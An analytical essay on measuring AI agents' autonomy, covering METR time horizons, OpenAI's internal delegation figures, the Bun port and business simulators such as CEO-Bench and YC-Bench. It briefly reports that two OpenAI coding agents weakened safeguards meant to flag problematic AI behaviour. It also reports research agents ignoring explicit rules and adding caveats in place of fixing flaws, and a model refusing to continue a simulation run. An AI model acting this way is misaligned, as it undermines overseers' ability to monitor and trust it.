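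Long software tasks are valuable in their own right, and METR never claimed to measure all work, but this limits the use of the trend in an argument about companies. In some fields, the time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time was only weakly related to AI success at understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

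Even where the method works, a time horizon applies only to the kind of tasks used to measure it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to a collection of mathematical programming problems. The method ranked the models clearly, and a different formula for the decline in success gave much the same ranking. But according to the paper, the horizons depend on the choice of human times, the type of problem and the mix of attempts available for each model. A two-hour horizon in mathematics therefore need not mean the same level of ability as one in software.

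Work can also pass every automatic test and still be unacceptable. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real programming problems. They rejected these changes for poor code quality and for breaking the project's conventions.

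If only half of the work that passes the tests were acceptable at every task length, a model that passes half the time would produce acceptable work a quarter of the time. To reach 50%, it would have to pass the tests on every attempt. The fitted curve never gets that high, so the model would have no 50% time horizon. This calculation is too harsh in one respect, because maintainers also reject human work and then accept it after corrections, which an agent could often make too. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same reviewers and the same number of revisions.

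### METR's update of November 2026

METR tried to address several of these problems in an update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) evaluates publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research. The new suite includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended.

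According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR found that some AI capabilities were still improving exponentially. So the trend continued beyond the range that the old tasks could usefully measure. But the longer tasks rely on estimates of human time, which makes the new values vulnerable to errors that grow with task length. Nguyen and Fithian's question about the shape of the difficulty curve also applies to the new values.

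METR also tested judgement more directly. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. A good evaluation has to measure something worth knowing, be feasible to run and resist cheating. A program cannot easily check these qualities, and the designer has to choose what to measure, so the task is a small example of open-ended research.

METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The same article says that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if an evaluation can meet the bar without being useful, for instance if it is competently designed but METR has no reason to run it.

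The change over the year is some evidence against the idea that scaling improves only verifiable work. The strength of this evidence is hard to judge because ratings like these have no units. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" might be most of the way to a useful design or only a small part of it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

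In another task, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Philosophy is very different from engineering, but the result is some evidence that models cannot yet grade one another's attempts at open-ended work reliably enough for RL.

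## What autonomous engineering requires and how far models have come

A task in METR's suite begins with written instructions and ends when a program scores the result. But Lee notes that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, goals can change, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work is any good. Marcus adds that a software engineer may have to oversee a project for months or years.

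It helps to divide engineering into four levels, according to how much the agent has to decide for itself.

| Level | What the agent starts with | What would show competence |
|---|---|---|
| Specified change | A program and a description of one change to it | The program's maintainers accept the change without correcting it |
| Specified project | A full description of a system, or an old system to reproduce | The result passes tests the agent has not seen, and people can use it |
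| Vague need | A problem in the words of a customer or manager | People with the problem prefer the result to what a good engineer makes of the same request |
| Ownership | A live system with users | For months, the system keeps working and adapts to new needs without human rescue |

Suppose a clinic's patients often miss appointments. "Send each patient a text message the day before" is a specified change. A 40-page description of a new booking system is a specified project. "Too many patients don't turn up" is a vague need, and the agent would have to find out why. If patients stay away because cancelling is difficult, reminders will not help much. An agent that owned the system would also have to keep it running when the clinic opens a second site or the company that sends the messages goes out of business.

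Autonomous engineering requires all four levels, because it runs from a vague goal to a maintained system. Ownership takes the longest to test, but researchers could approximate the test by giving an agent twenty changes to make to the same program, revealing them one at a time. If each change makes the program 10% harder to alter, the twentieth takes about six times as much work as the first, even if every change passes its tests.

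### Rewriting Bun and building a browser

The port of Bun to Rust in July 2026 was a very large, specified project. AI agents translated almost 49,000 lines a day from Zig, Bun's original language. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, didn't write the code, but he kept correcting how the agents worked.

Bun's test suite contains about two assertions for every line of the program. With a suite like this, an unreliable programmer can produce a fairly reliable program. Suppose the agents translate 10,000 functions and get 99% of them right at the first attempt. That leaves 100 faulty functions, and without tests nobody would know which ones. If the tests detect 95% of the faults and the agents repair those, 5 remain.

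The old program was also a complete specification, so when it was unclear what a function should do, the agents could check what the Zig version did. People had already decided on Bun's features and how it should handle strange input, and they had written the tests. Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a year covers only the translation. The test suite also does little to measure whether people will find the new code easy to understand and change.

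In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, tried a project with less to copy. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 worked on a web browser for a week without human intervention. The project could take a human team months. Some agents planned, some wrote code and some judged the results, across millions of lines.

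Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that the browser "kind of works". One of the company's engineers said he would not replace Chrome with it. Goldman calls the browser buggy and incomplete, and gives no score on a standard browser test. The agents that acted as judges belonged to the same swarm, so their approval is weak evidence that the browser was correct.

Building a browser is much closer to a specified project than an open-ended one, although Goldman calls it open-ended. Public standards describe in great detail how a browser should treat a web page, and anyone can open the same page in an existing browser to see the expected result. The agents had to decide how to organise the program, but not what it was for or whether anybody needed it.

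The programmer Simon Willison had predicted that someone would build a full browser largely with AI by 2029. After seeing Cursor's result, he said he might have been off by three years. Cursor's browser only partly works, so it does not quite fulfil the prediction. But the agents kept working for a week on a project that Willison considers one of the most complicated he can imagine, and they used a model that several others had overtaken by the autumn.

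The Bun port turned out much better than the browser, possibly because its agents used a later model, had a person correcting them, and started from a working program with tests containing a million assertions. Nobody can tell from two cases how much each factor contributed. Repeating the port with the same model but without the tests, or without Sumner's corrections, would help show this.

Smaller ports show the limits of such checks. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge* describes eight projects in which research groups used agents to update scientific software. In one, agents rebuilt STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that finds where short pieces of genetic sequence belong in a genome. The team ran the old and new versions on 10,000 yeast sequences, and the results agreed in more than 99.8% of cases.

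That is close agreement, but at the same rate an experiment with 50 million sequences would produce about 90,000 differences. A biologist would have to determine whether these were spread randomly over the genome, which would be harmless, or concentrated in the gene under study, which would be serious. Across the eight projects, the agents did well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably judge whether the results were scientifically correct. Much of the human work moved from writing code to checking it.

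### Research that experts have to judge

Researchers can also test agents on work that has no old program to match. Peter Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute did this in July 2026 with a method they call shadow evaluation, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions. Agents then had six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute and model use, to answer the questions and write their own papers. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online.

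The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors clearly rejected both papers. Kirgis and colleagues then spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents proposed some research directions that impressed the experts, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course again.

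The agents also stopped when they had spent less than half of their budget for model use and had hours left before the deadline. They ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to request a review and how long the paper could be. These failures have little to do with research judgement. A program can check the length of a paper or the money left in a budget, so developers could probably train agents to do better on both.

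The agents had AI tools that reviewed their drafts, and AI as Normal Technology reports that these reviews raised many of the objections the experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of running better experiments. This partly supports the idea that models could score one another's open-ended work, because the reviews identified many of the faults. But they did not lead to better papers, so a training method based on such reviews would have to reward agents for improving the work rather than for adding caveats.

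Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had reasons to be harsh, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own approach to the same question. Six days is also little time, even for an agent that works without breaks. To separate lack of judgement from lack of time, human researchers who are new to the questions would have to get the same six days, and the same reviewers would have to review both sets of papers without knowing which is which.

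### Everyday work at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on thousands of everyday tasks that its researchers give to agents. These tasks cover more kinds of work than the case studies, and nobody designed them to be easy to score. OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026, the share agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

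Success also varied greatly by task type. The table combines rates from OpenAI with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
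| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

Most of this work is specified, so vague goals can't be the main reason for the spread. An agent that monitors a training run can compare a stream of numbers with expected values. Code that serves a model to users has to be correct and fast on many chips at once, and small mistakes can be expensive. Agents are also better at observing and explaining a system than at building part of it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

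The spread in success rates makes the overall improvement harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Suppose they delegate only monitoring and serving code, and agents succeed at the rates in the table. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%, even though the agents have not improved.

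The figures could also understate how much the agents improved. In its September report, OpenAI found that researchers gave agents longer and more high-level tasks as the year went on, and the tasks within each length band may also have become harder. OpenAI could settle the question by giving October's agents a fixed sample of March's tasks, at least for tasks whose starting conditions it could recreate.

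OpenAI's method of judging success is a further problem. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate from records of the work how long a person would have needed, and to judge the outcome. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably included much of the open-ended work, since its success is hard to establish. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI changed its method for the November figures, so the two reports are not directly comparable.

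They also use different standards of success. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet this definition and still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks on its own, because it can ask for help. OpenAI acknowledged that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of that length.

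### What researchers pay for and what they keep

Researchers have increased their use of agents very quickly. By mid-August, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of model time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October, according to OpenAI, the median was $2,400 and the 90th percentile was $23,000. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Some of the growth came from a switch to more expensive models.

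The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, 11 times the earlier level. Most researchers now run at least four agents at once during their busiest periods. As the newsletter points out, running time measures activity, not the quality of what the agents produce.

A survey of 101 members of the research staff gives a better idea of the value. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is a large gain for tools that hardly anyone used heavily at the start of the year, but it is far below the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The question was hypothetical,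 and the implied gain would be smaller if large teams waste some of their members' time.

People still make most of the research decisions. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up very little of what its agents wrote, and says people set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. Some researchers also complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that someone has to check closely.

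For the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. These are recollections from a few interviews, and it is often hard to tell who had an idea in a conversation, but they suggest that agents now do more than carry out instructions.

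Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to showing whether a model can handle a vague need. The company says its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, according to The Rundown AI, and Infobae reports that none of the work was fully autonomous. A broad prompt from an engineer who already knows what the team needs is also easier to interpret than a customer's complaint.

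### Is the real time horizon 16 minutes?

Naam gives the most pessimistic reading of these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He puts the agents' 80% time horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. The OpenAI figure is generous because he raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

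Naam compares these times with estimates based on benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five points on the ECI, so a model's ECI score gives a rough estimate of its horizon. The estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons at those companies. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

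Much of this depends on the choice of 80%. One can fit METR's formula for the success rate to OpenAI's two published rates for each month by treating every task in the shorter band as 2.8 hours long and every task in the longer band as 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
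| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The estimated 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's adjusted figure partly by luck, because the fit is crude and 16 minutes is far below the two to eight hours that the data cover. But the fit shows how the same results can support opposite conclusions about progress. The 80% horizon hardly moved in seven months, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend since 2023.

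The two horizons diverge because success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which made the curve flatter. A flatter curve reaches 80% only at much shorter task lengths. If agents had completed 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper and the implied 80% horizon would have been longer, at 28 minutes. Small changes in the 80% horizon therefore mean very little, since it can rise even when agents do worse.

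The gap to the benchmarks is also smaller at 50% success. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is about seven times the 2.2 hours at OpenAI. The true ratio is probably larger, since OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October. Naam cites Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models. If that estimate refers to 50% success, the ratio would be 14 to 18.

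The gap also comes from differences in whose working time is used to measure task length. METR times skilled programmers who are often new to the code, whereas an OpenAI researcher may have worked with it for years. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. The same job might then count as five hours in METR's suite and 30 minutes at OpenAI.

Naam replies, correctly, that his gaps are much larger than tenfold. But if the full factor of ten applies, they shrink from 33 and 41 to 3.3 and 4.1, which METR's trend since 2023 would cover in seven to nine months. If insiders are only three times as fast, gaps of about 11 and 14 remain. The correction also depends on whose speed the human-time estimates from OpenAI's classifier represent. Errors in those estimates would also flatten the curve, because some tasks labeled as 20 minutes would take hours, keeping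 the success rate on "short" tasks well below 80%.

Ambiguous requests have a similar effect. If 15% of requests are impossible to satisfy as written, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 59% to reach 50%. Naam's adjustment is fair for comparing OpenAI's tasks with METR's, which have clear instructions, but it is less appropriate for measuring autonomy, because an autonomous engineer has to notice that a request is ambiguous and find out what the person wants.

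The comparison is even harder because researchers don't delegate a random sample of their work. They may keep the most delicate jobs for themselves, in which case agents would do even worse on research as a whole. Or they may try an agent on anything, because a failed attempt takes only a minute of their typing. That would lower the success rate without showing much about the agent's limits. As agents improve, researchers will probably give them harder jobs, so a horizon based on delegated work could stay short indefinitely.

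Naam is right about the practical point, since a manager who reads that a model has a 16-hour horizon and hands it two days of ordinary work will often be disappointed. Naam's factor of 33 is much less reliable as a measure of how far the benchmarks overstate ability, because an unknown but possibly large part of it comes from the 80% threshold and from comparing newcomers with insiders. The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker still, because it depends on a part of the curve that moves with small changes in the data.

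### From more code to products that last

Even if agents reliably completed every specified change, the number of products a team finishes would grow by less than its coding speed. Suppose a team needs 100 days for a product and spends 40 of them writing code and the rest finding out what users need, agreeing on a design and testing the result with users. If agents make the coding ten times as fast, the product takes 64 days, and the team can finish 56% more products a year. If the extra code also adds ten days of reviewing, the gain falls to 35%.

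OpenAI expects this pattern in its own research. As agents take over some tasks, those that are hardest to automate will take up more of the researchers' time and limit the pace of progress. OpenAI also warns that the amount of code a team writes is easy to count but has an uncertain relationship to research progress. Its models' scores on an internal version of the ECI have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI measures a rise of 14 points a year for the best public models. The scores so far show nothing like an 11-fold increase, although the two benchmarks differ, and the effect of the autumn's surge in agent use may not show yet because models take months to finish.

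Checking can suddenly become the bottleneck. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Product mistakes can be harder to check than a wrong sign, which mathematicians can agree on, because a product that solves the wrong problem may look finished until customers ignore it.

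Evidence about ownership is the thinnest, and it covers only parts of looking after a system. Agents at OpenAI are good at monitoring training runs and troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams that held sessions to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. At Anthropic, Claude has diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. In each case, people remained responsible for the system and decided what it should do next.

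Owning a system also requires an agent to leave some things alone. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. A human engineer with broad permissions can do the same kind of damage, and companies limit it with reviews and separate approvals. If agents need a person to approve every important change for this reason, they may not be able to own a system even after they have the technical skill.

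The rewritten Bun could supply some of the missing evidence. Its users will report bugs that no assertion covers and ask for features that the Zig version never had. If its developers record how often people have to step in and whether each change takes more work than the last, outsiders can see how well agents maintain a large program that agents wrote.

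## Simulated companies as a test of open-ended work

Agents that maintain the new Bun will work on a program whose purpose people settled long ago, whereas the founder of a company starts with no product, customers or tests to pass. Two proposals from 2023 used this kind of work as a test for AI.

*Clarifying and predicting AGI*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, suggests ranking AI systems by the length of task at which they match experts. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people.) A "one-hour AGI" beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have an hour per task. Founding a start-up is one of Ngo's examples of a task for a one-month AGI. His standard is far more demanding than METR's time horizon, so a model with a 16-hour horizon is not a 16-hour AGI.

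Mustafa Suleyman, then running the start-up Inflection AI, proposed a test in which an AI would get $100,000 and have to turn it into $1 million within a few months by selling something online. The AI would research and design the product, deal with manufacturers and run the marketing, while people would only approve certain steps, such as opening a bank account.

Profit is an attractive score because it depends on whether customers pay, not on how well the business plan reads, but it also depends heavily on luck. An agent that put the whole $100,000 on a fair bet at nine to one would pass Suleyman's test one time in ten without running a business. Most competent people would probably fail to multiply their money by ten in a few months, so one failure would be weak evidence that an AI lacks ability. A fairer version would give many AIs and many people the same starting money and compare their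 results.

Both proposals also combine several jobs. A founder has to find a problem people will pay to have solved, build a solution, sell it, and decide how to use money and staff. A founder also has to notice when a plan has failed, which may be the hardest part to test. This requires sticking with a good plan through a bad month but dropping a bad one before the money runs out.

### Tests of separate jobs

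Some benchmarks test these jobs one at a time. TheAgentCompany, from 2024, had agents work as employees of a simulated software company. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent completed only 30% of TheAgentCompany's tasks. That result is now mainly of historical interest, since the models were much weaker than today's.

*CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026) introduces a newer suite of this type from the company Turing. The suite's fictional business sells sleep products and has over 1,100 files, including accounts, contracts, board papers and a year of internal messages. Experts wrote more than 500 financial and operational tasks about it, and Turing has published and scored 40 of them.

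Someone else has already decided that these tasks need doing, so a high score would not show that an agent can run the business. An agent could prepare an excellent budget for a product that nobody wants. A test of how well an agent runs a company has to let its decisions change what happens next.

### NovaMind's 500 days

Researchers at Princeton built a test of this second kind, *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), which has almost the same name as Turing's. It puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash after 500 simulated days. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

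The agent writes programs that use 34 tools. It can use them to set prices and usage limits, buy advertising aimed at particular groups of customers, pay for product development, rent server capacity, negotiate with large clients and post on a simulated social network. It can also search 19 tables of business records. The software clears the agent's history of actions at the start of each simulated week, so the agent has to rely on the notes it has kept.

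NovaMind's market contains 26 groups of customers, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. The simulation represents the product as little more than a number for quality. An ordinary customer subscribes if the price is within their budget and the quality is high enough for that price. The agent has to infer customers' budgets, quality thresholds and satisfaction from sales, cancellations, support requests and complaints.

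The simulator multiplies several influences to get the expected number of potential customers each day. In simplified form:

new prospects = reputation × room left in the market × season × economy × social media × demand surges × (advertising + referrals)

If NovaMind's reputation falls by 20% and the economic factor falls by 10%, the same advertising brings in 28% fewer prospects. The agent sees a noisy count of new customers and gets economic figures late. It could easily blame the advertising and cut it, even though advertising was the only one of the three factors that hadn't fallen.

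Delays make such mistakes harder to spot. Advertising and development cost money immediately, but customers pay only on their billing days, and research projects take days or weeks. Satisfaction is a running average, so a server failure today may lead to cancellations at a later renewal. Cancellations damage NovaMind's reputation, which reduces the number of new prospects.

Competitors also raise the quality that customers expect, so an agent that spends nothing on development loses customers even if its product stays the same. Competitors can copy much of any general improvement to the product, typically 20% to 50% at a time, but find it harder to copy improvements made for one group of customers.

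A successful company in this simulator usually has to lose money first. In the best run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 and eventually reached $12.6 million.

### Bankruptcy and excessive caution

In the July version of the test, Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. They counted 25 bankruptcies in the 48 runs. Only three models finished any run above $1 million. Their best results were $12.6 million for Claude Fable 5, $11.3 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.4 million for Claude Opus 4.8. All three also went bankrupt at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so twice, both times around day 190.

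Four models went bankrupt in every run. One of them, xAI's Grok 4.20, lasted only 36 days on average. Another nine reached day 500 at least once but lost most of their money. The best of these finished with $365,000, so an agent that did nothing and kept its starting $1 million would probably have beaten 13 of the 16 models.

Claude Opus 4.7, one of the weaker models, failed through caution rather than reckless spending. It reacted to setbacks by cutting its spending and waiting, and finished its best run with $71,000. This approach protects cash for a few weeks, but the company loses customers and income as competitors improve.

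The stronger models kept adjusting their plans for longer and wrote more notes about what to do if something went wrong. They also predicted their cash balance four weeks ahead more accurately. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20. These comparisons cover only a handful of models, so they cannot show which habits increased earnings.

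Good analysis was not enough to keep a business healthy. On day 231 of its best run, Opus 4.8 wrote a program to estimate how many customers would renew, and found that none of the roughly 10,600 later customers on one plan who were due for renewal had stayed. The program was competent, but the customer base Opus 4.8 had built was about to leave.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both ended their best runs with no customers. The scoring doesn't penalise this, since only cash counts and the simulation ends on day 500. Fable 5 kept its customers until the last week, but on day 469 it was following a plan to cut weekly operations spending from $35,000 to $7,000 over the final five weeks. Running down the business is sensible in a game with a known last day, but the owner of a real company would also care what the business was worth afterwards.

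### How much the benchmark's numbers can bear

Chen and colleagues also tested a simple program that uses no AI model. It sells three plans at $12, $25 and $55, concentrates on one customer group, and spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and $750 a day on advertising. It finished with $15.8 million, more than any model.

This comparison favored the program over the models. The researchers tried 24 versions of the program on the same simulated market that the models faced, and kept the best one. They also let it use the simulator's own table of which advertising channel works best for each customer group, which the models had to discover. Still, the result shows that a company could make a large profit in this market without clever analysis, by choosing a group of customers and spending steadily on them. With no revenue, that spending would bring the cash down to $100,000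 in roughly four months, so the plan also requires a willingness to keep spending while the balance falls.

The models' own scores are not very stable either. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that in June Fable 5 had $47.2 million, Opus 4.8 had $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 had $21.3 million. All three beat the simple program, which scored the same in June and July. In the July version, GPT-5.5's best completed run ended with $33,000.

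Part of this difference could be chance. A model that makes a profit in a third of its runs on average has a 70% chance of at least one profitable run in three attempts and a 30% chance of none, so it could look either good or hopeless. The June results for Fable 5 are also harder to interpret, because the model refused to continue in one run and Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests in the other two.

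A change in the rules may explain more. The July paper describes the effect of usage limits in two ways. In the main text, a limit too low for a customer's needs subtracts from the quality the customer perceives. In the appendix, it reduces the whole quality score towards zero. Under the first rule, a company might sell subscriptions that customers could hardly use, save most of the computing costs and still keep some buyers. If the researchers introduced the second rule in July, they may have closed a loophole that the June models had found. This is a guess, but it would fit the unchanged score of the simple program, provided its plans allowed enough usage.

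The upper end of the scale is uncertain too. Chen and colleagues estimate that the highest possible score is about $2.2 billion, but warn that nobody has shown a strategy that reaches it. Their calculation has the company start every type of research project on the first day, which would cost $9.2 million. The company has only $1 million, so the true maximum must be lower, perhaps much lower.

### A start-up, a supermarket and a vending machine

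Other simulators make different parts of the job difficult. In YC-Bench, the agent runs a start-up with a fixed staff for one simulated year. It chooses contracts from a marketplace and assigns employees to them. About a third of the clients are untrustworthy. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the simulator increases the work until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. A missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised payment.

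Suppose every contract pays $50,000, and the agent completes every contract from an honest client and none from dishonest ones. If it accepts contracts without checking who the client is, it earns an average of $27,500 per contract before wages, compared with $50,000 if it avoids dishonest clients. Dishonest clients aren't labelled, but their names don't change, so the agent only has to remember which clients caused trouble before.

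The software keeps only the last 20 turns of the agent's history, plus whatever the agent writes in a notebook. According to He and colleagues, use of this notebook was the strongest predictor of success. In about two-thirds of the runs, the agent never wrote a note about avoiding any of the bad clients. These clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies, and half of the models accepted their contracts more often than they would have by choosing at random.

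Five of the 12 models made a profit on average, and three of them finished with more than $1 million. These three focused on one or two clients early. Completing work for a client builds trust, which reduces the work needed on that client's later contracts by up to half. Early choices therefore affect the whole year. Most models spread their work across too many clients to benefit.

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket with 96 products, using real sales records to set prices and demand. The agent starts with 30,000 (the paper names no currency) and pays 600 a day in rent. It orders stock, sets prices and chooses which products to shelve. Four of the seven models lasted between 58 and 73 days, while the starting money alone would cover 50 days of rent with no sales.

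Only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro survived all 180 days, and both ended with less than they started with. GPT-5.5 finished with a net worth of about 24,400. A fixed policy that could see information hidden from the models finished with 131,500.

That ratio understates how well GPT-5.5 did, because it is calculated after 108,000 in rent over 180 days. Before rent, GPT-5.5 earned about 102,000 on top of its starting budget, roughly half the 210,000 earned by the fixed policy, which had privileged knowledge. After rent, GPT-5.5 lost about 6,000, while the fixed policy made about 102,000.

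GPT-5.5 chose badly even when it had the evidence. Before 97% of its orders and price changes, it looked up all the kinds of information that Zhang and colleagues considered necessary, yet customers returned 6.5% of what it sold, compared with 2.0% for the fixed policy. The models tended to choose suppliers by price, which they could see directly, and gave too little weight to quality, which they had to infer from reviews and returns.

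Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 covers a much smaller business, a vending machine that the agent runs for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, and scores an agent by its average balance over five runs. Feedback is quick because overpricing reduces sales almost immediately. Once an agent has found good suppliers and products, it can keep reordering.

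The table compares the four simulators. For the first three, it gives the highest score published in each paper. For Vending-Bench 2, it gives the Fable 5 result that Chen and colleagues cite, which may not be the highest on the leaderboard.

| Test | Start | Simulated time | Model result | Reference result | Recent models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench, July 2026 | $1 million | 500 days | $12.6 million (Claude Fable 5, best of 3 runs) | $15.8 million (simple program) | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
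| YC-Bench, April 2026 | $200,000 | 1 year | $1.27 million (Claude Opus 4.6, average of 3 runs) | – | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 |
| RetailBench, 2026 | 30,000 | 180 days | 24,400 (GPT-5.5, selected run) | 131,500 (policy with hidden information) | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500 | 1 year | about $5,700 (Claude Fable 5, average of 5 runs) | – | Claude Fable 5 |

Fable 5 multiplied its money more than tenfold in two of these tests, which is the return Suleyman asked for, though it had much longer than a few months. GPT-5.5 lost money in the supermarket. Returns can't be compared between simulators because they depend too much on rents, competitors and starting capital. In CEO-Bench, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did significantly better when the researchers removed the competitor.

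The table does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so its results probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. Under the same CEO-Bench rules, the highest final balance from three runs per model rose from $71,000 for Opus 4.7 to $2.4 million for Opus 4.8, and from $33,000 for GPT-5.5 to $11.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What carries over to real companies

The great advantage of a simulator is that researchers can repeat the same 500 days, which makes it easier to distinguish a manager's skill from luck. Nobody could found the same real company three times with each of 16 managers. Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench cost $265 in model use.

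Failures in a simulator are probably more informative than successes, because a simulated company is easier to run than a real one. NovaMind has no lawsuits, security breaches or quarrels among its staff, and its records are complete. A model that forgets which clients cheated it in YC-Bench will presumably have the same trouble in a real business, where the warning signs are less regular. Such lapses don't necessarily mean that current architectures lack some ability, since better notes or more training might correct them.

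There are two reasons to be cautious even about the models' failures. First, the software a model runs in affects its results. Fable 5 did worse in CEO-Bench when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than in the researchers' own minimal software, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in OpenAI's Codex. Both models acted less often in these tools, perhaps because the tools' instructions are meant for programming. Second, Chen and colleagues compare the models with a simple program and a theoretical maximum, but not with people. If most experienced managers would also bankrupt NovaMind on their first attempt, a model's bankruptcy is weak evidence that it manages worse than they do.

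High scores will become harder to interpret as developers start to train on such simulators. One of the main obstacles to RL on business decisions is having to wait weeks for customers to respond, and a simulator removes it. A training step with 768 attempts, as in Khatri and colleagues' set-up, would cost about $200,000 at Fable 5's price per run. That is expensive but affordable for a large developer, whose own costs would be lower.

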